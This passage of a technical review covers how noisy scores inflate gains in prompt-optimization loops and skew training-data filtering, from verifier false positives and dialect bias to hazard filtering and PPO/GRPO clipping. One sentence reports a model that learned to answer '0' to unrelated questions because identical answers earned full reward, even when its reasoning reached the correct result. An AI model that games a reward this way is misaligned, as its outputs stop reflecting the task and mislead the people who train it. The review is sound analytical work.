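| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

In every setting, using more selection items greatly reduced how much the scores overstated the model's performance, although the reduction on Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance. The extra items clearly improved the final instruction only on TREC. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points, but the model did not improve.

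One failed hypothesis was that greedy loops with 16 items would make the model worse on Banking77. Accuracy had fallen by 5.4 points in three exploratory runs, but it fell by only 0.6 in the eight new runs and did not fall at all in four of them. Drift towards worse instructions is therefore possible in theory but not well established in practice.

The model's predictions were right on average for changes accepted in the first round. With 16 items, the measured gains from these changes were too high by 9.1 points, and the model predicted 9.0. In single settings the prediction was often several points off. On Banking77, for example, the model predicted 7.0 points and the observed value was 12.9. For changes accepted over an incumbent that had already won on the same items, measured gains were too high by only 5.2 points, while the fresh-item model predicts 9.7. This fits lock-in, because an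 incumbent's lucky score lowers every later measured gain, but it isn't proof, since Hu and Tang did not vary the incumbent's luck separately.

Drawing new items in every round removes lock-in, but this may not help when most proposals are harmful. In a small exploratory comparison on TREC with 64 items, it led the loop to accept about twice as many changes (33 against 16 over three runs), and the final gain was smaller (14.4 points against 21.3). This is weak evidence, because the runs with new items also produced fewer usable candidates.

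Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, had the same problem when starting from a good instruction. Over eight runs with 16 items, it appeared to gain 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the apparent gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

### Two prompt optimizers

Developers often use ready-made tools instead of writing their own loop. Hu and Tang tested two, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA rewrites instructions after analyzing failures, keeps a pool of programs and returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a set of instructions at the start and searches among them. The table shows the gain in validation score, then the gain on held-out items.

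| Tool and task | 16 validation items | 256 validation items |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 → 18.5 | 17.0 → 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 → 3.7 | 4.5 → 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 → 5.8 | 12.1 → 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 → −1.6 | 2.5 → 0.1 |

For GEPA, the larger validation set corrected the reported gain but did not produce better programs. Both set sizes had the same limit of 2,250 scored answers. Testing each program took fewer answers with 16 validation items than with 256, so the pool grew to 91 programs instead of nine. The extra search apparently made up for the poorer measurement.

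MIPROv2 had nearly the same instructions to choose from with the smaller and larger sets, so the larger set could improve the choice. On TREC, the larger set doubled the real gain but required sixteen times as much evaluation.

The overstatement was just as large when GEPA started from a strong program. With 16 items, the validation score rose by 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. These results concern the scores that GEPA uses internally, whereas its developers measured their published gains on separate test sets.

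### Stricter acceptance rules

If greedy acceptance lets in harmful changes, a higher bar should help. How high it should be depends on what the proposer usually produces. Suppose candidates change accuracy by μ on average, with a spread of s, and the measurement has independent noise of standard deviation e. The rule that maximizes expected improvement in a single round accepts the best candidate only if its measured gain exceeds

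−μ × e² / s²

In a pilot with the 7B model on TREC, later rewrites had an average effect (μ) of −7.2 points, with a spread of 7.2 points. With noise of 7.9 points, a candidate needs a lead of 8.7 points over the incumbent to be accepted. On 16 items, that means getting at least two more items right, whereas greedy acceptance requires only one. With 256 items, the required lead falls to about half a point. If proposals neither help nor harm on average, μ is zero and greedy acceptance is already the best rule.

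Hu and Tang tested a version of this rule that also allows for shared error. On single decisions with 16 fresh items, it raised accuracy by an average of 0.28 points, whereas greedy acceptance lowered it by 0.47. Most of the benefit came from accepting changes less often, in 8% of rounds compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. Of the changes the rule accepted, 59% were still harmful.

The advantage disappeared over whole runs on reused items. With 16 items, the rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.1. Another rule, select-then-confirm, chose the best candidate on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below greedy, with a standard error of 1.2. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the expected improvement did not appear. Lock-in may partly explain this, because it already makes greedy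 acceptance more cautious.

Conventional significance tests did worse on TREC. McNemar's test compares a candidate's wins (items only it gets right) with its losses (items only the incumbent gets right). At the 5% level, a candidate with no losses needs at least five wins, a measured gain of 31 points on a 16-item set. With one loss, it needs seven. The test rejected most real improvements along with the false ones, and lowered final accuracy by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger.

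*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with a test based on betting. Each candidate starts with a stake of 1, which grows by half for every item that only the candidate gets right and shrinks by half for every item that only the incumbent gets right. The loop accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. For a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds even though the loop checks the stake after every item and stops as soon as the stake reaches 20.

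ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 reused items. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it gave a large, known gain. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no improvement on a separate set of 120 items. The betting test accepted only the removal. In another experiment, no large gain was available, and the models drew their answers at random. Greedy acceptance still made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% brought no improvement, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The betting test accepted almost nothing, and accuracy stayed at its starting level.

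The two sets of results differ largely because the tasks differed in what improvements were available. A cautious test loses little when there is nothing to gain, or when there is one improvement so large that any test will find it. TREC offered many moderate improvements. In exploratory runs on TREC with 16 items, a similar betting test never accepted a change and so gained nothing, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. The published version accepts a change only if it has at least eight more wins than losses, which on 16 items means a measured gain of at least 50 points.

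The 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests a hundred useless candidates could still accept up to five of them on average. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee holds only for one fixed candidate tested on fresh items, not when a loop tests the best of four candidates on items it has used before.

### Correcting the reported gain

Estimating the winner's value accurately and choosing the best option are separate goals. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows how they relate. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 9, and the worse one wins with a score of 11. The score is 2 above the winner's true value but 1 above the value of the best option. The difference of 1 is the regret, the loss from choosing the worse option.

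In one set of simulations, the best method depended on the purpose and on how similar the options were. Choosing the option with the highest score gave the lowest regret, because it used all the data for the choice. When the options were similar, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value. Cross-fitting means choosing an option on one part of the data, scoring it on the rest, then swapping the parts and averaging the scores. When one option was clearly better, its uncorrected score was the best estimate.

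Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, also stress that correcting an estimate cannot make an ineffective policy effective. They propose choosing a policy partly for its chance of passing a later significance test. The policy with the best chance stays close to the existing one and departs from it most where the predicted benefit is large and the outcomes are not very noisy. This makes the improvement easier to prove but usually reduces the expected gain.

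The simplest way to correct the measured gain of a finished loop is to score its first and last instructions on items not used for selection. Hu and Tang tried this on 151 runs with 16 selection items. The loops' own scores overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, with a typical error (root mean square) of 15.5 points. Rescoring both instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop had used.

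The average real gain was only 6.2 points, so an audit of this size often cannot show whether a particular loop helped. Even with 128 items, the typical error was 4.4 points. Detecting gains of a few points takes several hundred items. The items also stop being fresh once someone uses the result to decide which run to keep.

Shrinkage needs no extra evaluations. It multiplies each accepted candidate's lead over its round's average by s²/(s² + u²), which developers can estimate from the loop's logs. This reduced the average bias to 0.7 points, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. In individual settings, the remaining bias ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinking towards the round's average removes only errors specific to individual candidates. When test items are reused, the incumbent's luck on those items shifts the whole round's scores, and shrinkage does not remove that shift.

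*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how to report performance after a prompt search has produced a final shortlist. It tests 11 open models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Its method, SIREN, repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two, weights the shortlisted prompts by their scores on one half, and evaluates the weighted mix on the other. The highest score among the shortlisted prompts on the whole pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value. In one group of 44 maths comparisons, using that highest score led to the right conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt 21 times, compared with 42 times for SIREN.

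These figures exaggerate the winner's curse because they compare the top prompt's score with the value of a weighted mix of prompts, and the top prompt may really be better than that mix. The weights hardly depend on the scores. For example, two prompts that score 30% and 35% get weights of 49% and 51%. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose the top prompt on one half of the pool and scored it on the other, the average result was 0.7 to 0.9 points below the highest score on the whole pool, which is a better guide to how much of that score was luck.

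Developers who have no fresh test items can still report an interval that accounts for picking the top scorer. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score, which is too narrow for a winner. The standard remedy treats all candidates as possible winners and divides the permitted 5% error among them. For ten candidates, this widens the interval to 2.81 standard errors on either side. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes the zoom correction, which divides the error almost entirely among candidates that could plausibly have won. If only two of the ten could have, the interval extends about 2.24 standard errors, and if no other candidate is close to the winner, it returns to 1.96. The method works even if the candidates' errors are related in unknown ways.

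The method helps little in a loop with a small selection set. With ten candidates and no assumptions about how their errors are related, a losing candidate widens the lower end of the interval unless it trails the winner by about 11 standard errors. With 16 items and an accuracy near 50%, one standard error is 12.5 points, so no candidate can trail that far. With 256 items, the required gap is still about 35 points. The method also assumes that the candidates were fixed before scoring, whereas a loop writes new ones based on earlier results.

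### When fresh data repeat the error

Fresh items remove selection bias only if the measurement on them is unbiased. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines cases where it isn't, such as decisions about where to settle refugees. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a different choice, so analysts often use a model to predict it. Some train one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it.

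One of their examples involves no noise. The outcome of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose, reaching 100 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops steeply to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. The line fits very well over almost the whole range, with a typical error of 5.8. It predicts that the best dose is 1, with an outcome of 99.5, but the true outcome at that dose is 0. A second sample, however large, gives the same line and the same false prediction, because the error comes from the shape of the model.

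Even a model that can represent the truth can predict a gain that doesn't exist. In another example, refugees' job prospects depend only on their skills, but almost all past refugees went to location B, so the data can't show whether skill matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large coefficients, attributes half of the effect to each explanation. The model then predicts that sending people with below-average skills to location A would improve their prospects. If one standard deviation of skill raises job prospects by b, the predicted average gain is about 0.2b, but the real gain is zero. A model trained on a separate sample splits the effect in the same way, so it wrongly confirms the gain.

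Bastani and colleagues ran a realistic simulation of refugee placement across 43 American locations in which no assignment could raise employment. Model-based evaluation still estimated gains of around 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% in published studies of real placements. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that derived a policy from data and estimated its benefit, 53 relied on model-based evaluation.

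A reliable alternative counts only the people whom a random process had already assigned to the location the new policy would choose, and gives more weight to those whose assignment was unlikely. This estimate is unbiased if the original assignment probabilities are known, but with 43 locations few people match, so it is very noisy.

Splitting the data works when there is a fixed number of options and each one's average score is an unbiased estimate of its value. A prompt loop that checks answers against a correct answer key gives unbiased scores on fresh items. A loop scored by a reward model may not, because a bias toward long answers, for example, carries over to fresh prompts. The audit would then show a gain even if the answers had only become longer.

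## Filtering training data by a noisy score

Developers also use noisy scores to decide what a model learns from. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each problem, a verifier checks them, and the model trains on the answers that pass. *WHALE* (2026) uses an online version, in which the model writes new answers during training. Before pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, developers remove web pages that a classifier flags as harmful or low-quality. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and unnecessary personal data.

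A filter that uses a noisy score can let wrong answers through, keep mostly answers to easy problems, and remove more text from some groups because it scores their text less precisely. These effects need separate treatment because correcting one can make another worse.

### Wrong answers that pass

Suppose a verifier passes 90% of correct answers (its recall) and 5% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). If the model solves a problem in half of its attempts, 100 attempts produce 45 correct answers that pass and 2.5 wrong ones, so about 5% of the kept answers are wrong. If the model solves 10% of attempts, the numbers are 9 and 4.5, and a third of the kept answers are wrong. If it solves 1%, they are 0.9 and 4.95, and about 85% are wrong. For a solve rate a, recall r and false-positive rate f, the general rule is

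wrong share = (1 − a)f / (ar + (1 − a)f)

The verifier is equally accurate in all three cases, but on hard problems far more of the answers it checks are wrong, so more wrong answers pass. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.5% reduces the share of passing answers that are wrong from 85% to 35% at a 1% solve rate.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in maths training data. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an answer passed, and asked human experts to check a random sample of the passing answers. The experts judged 28% to be false positives when the model needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Two language models doing the same check judged only 24% and 13% to be false positives in the five-to-eight group.

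Rule-based maths verifiers compare only the final answer with a known one, so they pass solutions that reach the right number through faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes this kind of false positive. Language models that judge the reasoning often miss the fault too. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserted errors into solutions and showed them to three judges. The judges accepted 90% to 98% of the unedited solutions, and nearly as many of those with a reasoning error but a correct final answer. When only the final number was wrong, the three judges' acceptance rates fell to 18%, 34% and 71%.

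Repeating a check removes only the errors that vary between checks. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) keeps an answer only if it passes three kinds of check every time. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model votes on its own answers, and the method discards any answer on which too few votes agree. The verifier's accuracy rose as the method required more agreement.

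If the verifier in the first example checked each answer three times with independent errors, and kept only answers that passed every check, it would keep 73% of correct answers and about one in 8,000 wrong answers. Even at a 1% solve rate, fewer than 2% of the kept answers would be wrong. But if it passed the same wrong answers every time, the extra checks would remove only correct answers, and the share of kept answers that were wrong would rise from 85% to 87%.

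The effect on the trained model seems modest. Rao and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a passing and a failing answer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of attempts per problem from two to 16 increased the number of pairs from 5,246 to 16,241, but the average score on five maths tests fell from 21.7 to 20.7. The original model scored 17.9. False positives may not explain the whole drop, because learning an answer the model rarely gives requires a larger change to the model, even when the answer is correct.

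*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) compared fine-tuning on 5,000 verified programs, 5,000 randomly chosen ones and 5,000 that had failed its tests. The verified set worked best. It slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's chance of solving a programming problem in one try, but clearly raised its chance of solving one within five or ten tries.

### Easy problems supply most of the answers

Suppose a model makes the same number of attempts at each problem in four equally large groups, and its success rates on the groups are 90%, 50%, 10% and 1%. If a perfect verifier keeps only the correct answers, the groups supply 60%, 33%, 7% and 0.7% of them. The kept answers are therefore skewed towards easy problems even when the verifier makes no errors.

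Chance determines which hard problems disappear completely from the training data. If the model attempts each problem four times, a problem it solves 10% of the time has a 66% chance of yielding no correct answer. Reinforcement learning can lose hard problems in a similar way when it drops prompts whose answers all score the same.

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a popular set of synthetic answers to MATH, a collection of competition maths problems. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels contained more problems than any other, but only 10.5% of the synthetic answers were to problems at that level, and 51.1% of those problems had no synthetic answer.

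In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues studied pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and called a pair easy if the gap in quality was large. Training on easy pairs consistently gave better results, even with noisy rewards, and training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset. This does not contradict the case for keeping hard problems, because an easy pair can come from a hard problem.

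### Text that the filter scores less precisely

Suppose two groups of web text have the same normal distribution of true quality, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier scores the first group exactly, but its scores for the second group contain independent noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. If developers keep everything that scores above a lenient cut, one standard deviation below the mean, they keep 84% of the first group and 76% of the second. A strict cut, one standard deviation above the mean, reverses the effect, and they keep 16% of the first group and 24% of the second.

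The problem may not be visible in the average quality of the kept text. With the lenient cut, that average is 0.29 standard deviations above the overall mean in both groups, although the second group has lost 1.5 times as much text as the first.

If the classifier has a constant offset, such as scoring every text in one group 0.29 too low, the error is bias from the start, not noise that the cut has turned into bias. With the lenient cut, this offset also reduces the share kept from 84% to 76%. With the strict cut, it reduces the share from 16% to 10%, whereas noise raises it. Comparing a lenient and a strict cut can therefore help to distinguish an offset from noise if the two groups are known to be equally good.

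Studies of real filters have mostly found differences that look like offsets. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues showed that a list of banned words removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language from C4, a large web corpus. According to counts in *Data Caricatures* (2025), the list cut the corpus by 8%, from 395 million to 365 million documents, but cut the documents that a classifier labelled as African American Language by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. The labels are rough, since human annotators found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the labelled texts they checked.

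*Data Caricatures* also tested 16 newer filters, which use trained models instead of word lists. Thirteen of them gave African American Language a lower average score than White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text. The comparison did not control for text quality, so real differences in content may explain part of the gap.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) cite a 2021 finding by Xu and colleagues that filtering out text with identity terms can make a model work less well for the people those terms describe. They also audited four filters on English web sentences that mention gender or origin. A list of sexual words flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people, compared with 61% for women and 47% for men. A list of slurs flagged a smaller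 share of the transgender mentions (3.5%) than of the cisgender ones (5.7%).

These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. They show how often each filter was responsible, not how much of each group's text is removed. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences in a sample of 500, but the sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate of false alarms among all flagged text.

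### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Developers of harm filters often accept many false alarms to catch more harmful text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this approach by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture.

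The first filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. On test documents, it caught 98% of the threat-related texts, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. In some versions, a second filter, a trained classifier, reviewed the flagged documents and could return them to the training data.

The list alone removed 8.42% of the web documents. Adding the classifier, with a cut at 0.5 on its scale from 0 to 1, reduced this to 0.94%. O'Brien and colleagues mostly used a cut of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the second mixture. A cut of 0.5 removed 2% of them.

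The classifier reads long documents in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Noise is therefore more likely to remove a long harmless document than a short one. If each harmless chunk had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter would remove 1% of harmless one-chunk documents but 9.6% of those with ten chunks.

The unfiltered model answered 36.3% of threat-related questions correctly without being shown the answer choices, where guessing gives 25%. The word list alone reduced this to 24.4%, and both filters together to 25.7%. The false alarms did little damage to general ability on standard tests. The average score on four such tests was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the list and 57.4% with both filters. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may still affect the model in ways that standard tests do not measure.

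The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. *DETER* (2026), which filtered medical text, reports much weaker protection. Its largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's prediction error. The two results use different measures, since O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions. But if so little text can restore knowledge of a subject, the documents a filter misses may matter more than those it removes by mistake. *DETER* did not systematically vary its classifier's quality, so it does not settle this question.

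Filtering may also work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other studies from 2025 in which models trained without toxic and otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as toxicity without such documents.

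### When the model writes its next training set

Small differences in what a filter keeps can accumulate if each model generates the training data for the next. With the lenient cut above, the filter keeps 84% of the precisely scored text and 76% of the noisily scored text. If the two start in equal amounts, and each new model exactly reproduces the mix it learned from, the noisily scored text falls to 47% of the total after one round and 27% after ten.

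The same can happen to hard problems. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) followed models that work with images and text through five rounds of training on their own correct answers. Problems a model already solved well supplied more of the data in each round, and the hardest ones less. Performance improved in the early rounds, then levelled off and in some runs declined. Drawing more answers per problem helped in the first round but made almost no difference later.

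In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) model such a loop mathematically. The verifier has its own estimate of the truth and accepts outputs that are close enough to it. A model's outputs scatter around the model's current estimate, and those nearer to the verifier's estimate are more likely to pass, so training on them moves the model towards the verifier's estimate. They prove that with enough data in each round, the model converges on that estimate. Making the verifier stricter changes only how fast the model converges.

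For example, suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, the model's starting estimate is 7, and each round closes a fifth of the gap between model and verifier. The model's estimate reaches 7.8 after one round and 9.95 after six. With more rounds, it passes 10 and approaches 11. A developer who stopped after six rounds would conclude that the verifier was very accurate.

Yi and colleagues tested the idea on a generator of handwritten digits trained on 500 real images. A second network judged how realistic each generated image looked, and the generator then trained on the best 10% for each digit. After 40 rounds, its error score (FID, where lower is better) was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Quality collapsed without filtering, and improvement stopped early or reversed with weaker judges. Selecting images separately for each digit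 prevented easy digits from dominating, but the judge still too often rejected unusual ways of writing a digit.

In another experiment, a small language model trained for 15 rounds on its own news summaries, using only the 12.5% that best matched human-written ones. Its scores rose and then levelled off, while a version trained on unfiltered summaries did not improve. The experiment shows that filtering can help, but it provides little evidence about biased verifiers because this one had access to the human-written summaries.

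Some methods have no reference answers and use a vote instead. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model writes several answers to each problem and is rewarded for each one that matches the most common answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model writes 15. If it gives the correct one 60% of the time, the majority is correct 79% of the time, but if it does so 40% of the time, the majority is correct only 21% of the time. If training then moves the model's own accuracy to those rates, the next majority is correct 99% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second, so an answer whose small initial lead may have been luck is now almost certain to win.

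Experiments have produced this kind of failure. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of majority-vote labels rose briefly for one model and then fell to zero. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement among answers rose much faster under voting than under training with true labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model gave the final answer 0 to unrelated science questions because identical answers earned the full reward. It did this even when its reasoning had reached the correct result.

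*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority votes can be wrong and still lead to much the same training as true labels. Errors in a batch of problems can largely cancel if they push the model in unrelated directions, but any component they share remains. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several safeguards against harmful voting errors, including one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. These reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

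### Quotas and inverse-probability weights

The simplest way to correct the skew toward easy problems is to set a quota of correct answers for each problem. Tong and colleagues had a model answer each problem until it had 40 correct answers. In a second version, they collected up to 192 correct answers for the hardest problems and proportionally fewer for easier ones. Across six maths tests, models trained on these datasets did better than models trained on the same number of ordinarily filtered answers. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead sets the number of attempts by difficulty, for example 2, 10 or 100.

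Quotas fail on problems that the model almost never solves. Tong and colleagues had to limit the number of attempts, so they never filled the quota for some problems. With a noisy verifier, the quota may instead fill up with wrong answers, which is worse. With the verifier from the first example and a 1% solve rate, collecting 40 passing answers takes about 680 attempts, and about 34 of the 40 are wrong.

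The table applies that verifier to the four equal groups of problems with solve rates of 90%, 50%, 10% and 1%.

| Rule | Wrong answers in the data | Data from the hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every passing answer | 8% | 4% |
| Same number of passing answers per problem | 31% | 25% |
| Weight each passing answer by its chance of being correct | 5% | 0.7% |

Rao and colleagues avoid some of this trade-off by having the model attempt each problem only twice. If both attempts fail, the model receives one of its failed solutions and the correct answer, and writes a corrected solution. To catch invented justifications, the method then hides the final answer and checks whether the model can derive it from the corrected reasoning. With 6,197 training pairs, the method scored an average of 22.2, compared with 20.7 for 16 attempts per problem. The method requires a known answer to every problem.

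Inverse-probability weighting can have the same effect as a quota without any new answers. It divides the weight of each kept item by the item's chance of being kept. In an example from *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals* (2025), an observation with a chance of 0.1 receives a weight of 10. For the two groups of web text, weights of 1/0.84 and 1/0.76 would restore equal shares. The chance should be the average for the group or problem, because using each item's own chance, given its quality, would also bring back the poor text that the developers wanted to remove.

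The weights become unreliable when some items' chances of surviving the filter are close to zero. If 99 items have a weight of 1 and one item has a weight of 100, the sample is only about as informative as four equally weighted items. If no items from a group survive, there is nothing to weight. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a compromise that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half turns a weight of 100 into 10, which reduces the variance but leaves some bias.

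The correction also fails if the estimated chances of selection leave out a relevant factor. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examined tests of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it determines the model's answer. Keeping only problems the model had solved raised the measured faithfulness rate by about 7 percentage points. Weights based on the number of reasoning steps removed only 23% to 34% of this increase, although no weight exceeded 4.

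Noise in the weights can also cause problems. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) compared ways of choosing fine-tuning data for a target task. A method that recalculated the weights each time it picked an item was unstable, and on one test it did worse than methods that only selected data without weighting it. Filtering first and then calculating the weights worked better.

### Soft filtering

A soft filter gives items near the cut a partial weight instead of keeping or dropping them. Suppose the weight rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the lenient cut, following the normal curve Φ(score + 1). The precisely scored group then keeps 76% of its total weight and the noisily scored group keeps 72%, which halves the gap between them from eight points to four.

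A soft cut like this has the same average effect as adding noise to every score and then applying a hard cut. It treats the two groups more equally partly by judging the precisely scored text less accurately. For example, a text in the precisely scored group that is two standard deviations below the mean in quality now receives a weight of 16%, whereas the hard cut would always remove it.

Soft weights can also reflect how likely an answer is to be correct, as in the last row of the table. This lowers the share of wrong answers from 8% to 5%, but it almost removes the hardest problems from the data. It also requires estimating the verifier's error rate on each kind of problem.

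*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to the ratings that train reward models. Error-detection software flagged between 1.4% and 48% of the ratings in five public datasets as possibly wrong. The paper's method fits the reward model to a chosen share of the data, leaving out the ratings that conflict most with those of similar texts. The method keeps some errors if that share is too high and discards good ratings if it is too low. At any setting, it can also exclude sincere but unusual preferences as errors.

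### Checking what the filter discarded

Developers need to know what the filter discarded to set any of these corrections properly. They can find out by labelling a random sample of the discarded items. If 20 of 400 sampled items are good, about 5% of all discarded items are good, with a standard error of about one percentage point. When several filters run in sequence, the sample has to include items discarded by each one.

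*TinyV* (2025) checked 226,000 answers to maths problems that a widely used rule-based verifier had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. For one source of problems, the share was over half. The most common cause was that the model's answer and the reference answer were in different languages. Such errors put whole groups of problems at a disadvantage, and drawing more answers in the same language would not remove them.

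A small sample of the discards is of little use when few of them are good. For problems with a 1% solve rate, the verifier in the first example rejects about one correct answer for every 940 wrong ones. A sample of 400 rejected answers would contain no correct ones about 65% of the time. The labels must also be more reliable than the filter, and that is doubtful if the labeller is a language model that overlooks the same faults.

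Developers can also keep a random 1% of the discarded items in the training data and give each a weight of 100. Every item then has a nonzero chance of being kept, so inverse-probability weighting can work in principle. But the large weights make training noisier, and in a harm filter the method would put back documents the developers wanted to keep out.

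## How clipping skews updates in PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning can use an answer's score to decide how much to raise or lower the probability of each token in it. Two common methods, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), clip these updates to limit how far one batch of answers moves the model. If the scores are pure noise, unclipped updates cancel out on average, but clipped updates usually make the model's answers less varied.

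### From scores to updates

The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the expected reward fastest. To estimate it, a program finds the direction that raises the log-probability of each token in the sampled answers, multiplies it by the answer's advantage A, and averages the results:

policy gradient ≈ average of A × ∇ log π(token)

Here π(token) is the probability the model assigns to the token at that point in the answer, and ∇ is the gradient. The advantage is the answer's reward minus a baseline. The update makes the answer's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

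PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict rewards. GRPO draws a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the baseline is 0.25, so the correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which introduces a small bias of its own (Petrenko, Lipkin et al., 2026, *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*).

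Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from the same batch. After the first update, the model differs from the one that generated the answers. PPO and GRPO correct for this by weighting each token by its probability ratio r, which is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If an update raises a token's probability from 10% to 12%, the updated model would generate it 1.2 times as often, so the token gets a weight of 1.2.

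### When clipping drops an update

Large ratios make training unstable. PPO and GRPO therefore maximize the average over tokens of

min( rA, clip(r, 1 − e_low, 1 + e_high) A )

where clip replaces any ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. The common setting of 0.2 for both e_low and e_high puts the limits at 0.8 and 1.2. Between them, clipping changes nothing. Outside them, the result depends on the sign of the advantage:

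| Advantage | Ratio above 1.2 | Ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Update dropped | Update kept |
| Negative | Update kept | Update dropped |

When the advantage is +1 and the ratio is 1.3, the objective is the smaller of 1.3 and the clipped value, 1.2. It stays at 1.2 if the ratio changes slightly, so its gradient is zero and the token drops out of the update. At a ratio of 0.7, the smaller value is 0.7, which still depends on the ratio, so the update can raise the token's probability again. When the advantage is −1, the gradient is zero at a ratio of 0.7, where the objective is −0.8, and nonzero at 1.3, where the objective is −1.3.

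Clipping thus drops an update only if the ratio is already outside the limits and the update would push it further out. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as a single test for limits that are both a distance e from 1: clipping keeps the update if A(r − 1) ≤ 0 or |r − 1| ≤ e.

Clipping never affects the first update on a fresh batch, because the model has not changed yet and every ratio is 1. It can begin only when the program reuses the batch.

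### Random rewards

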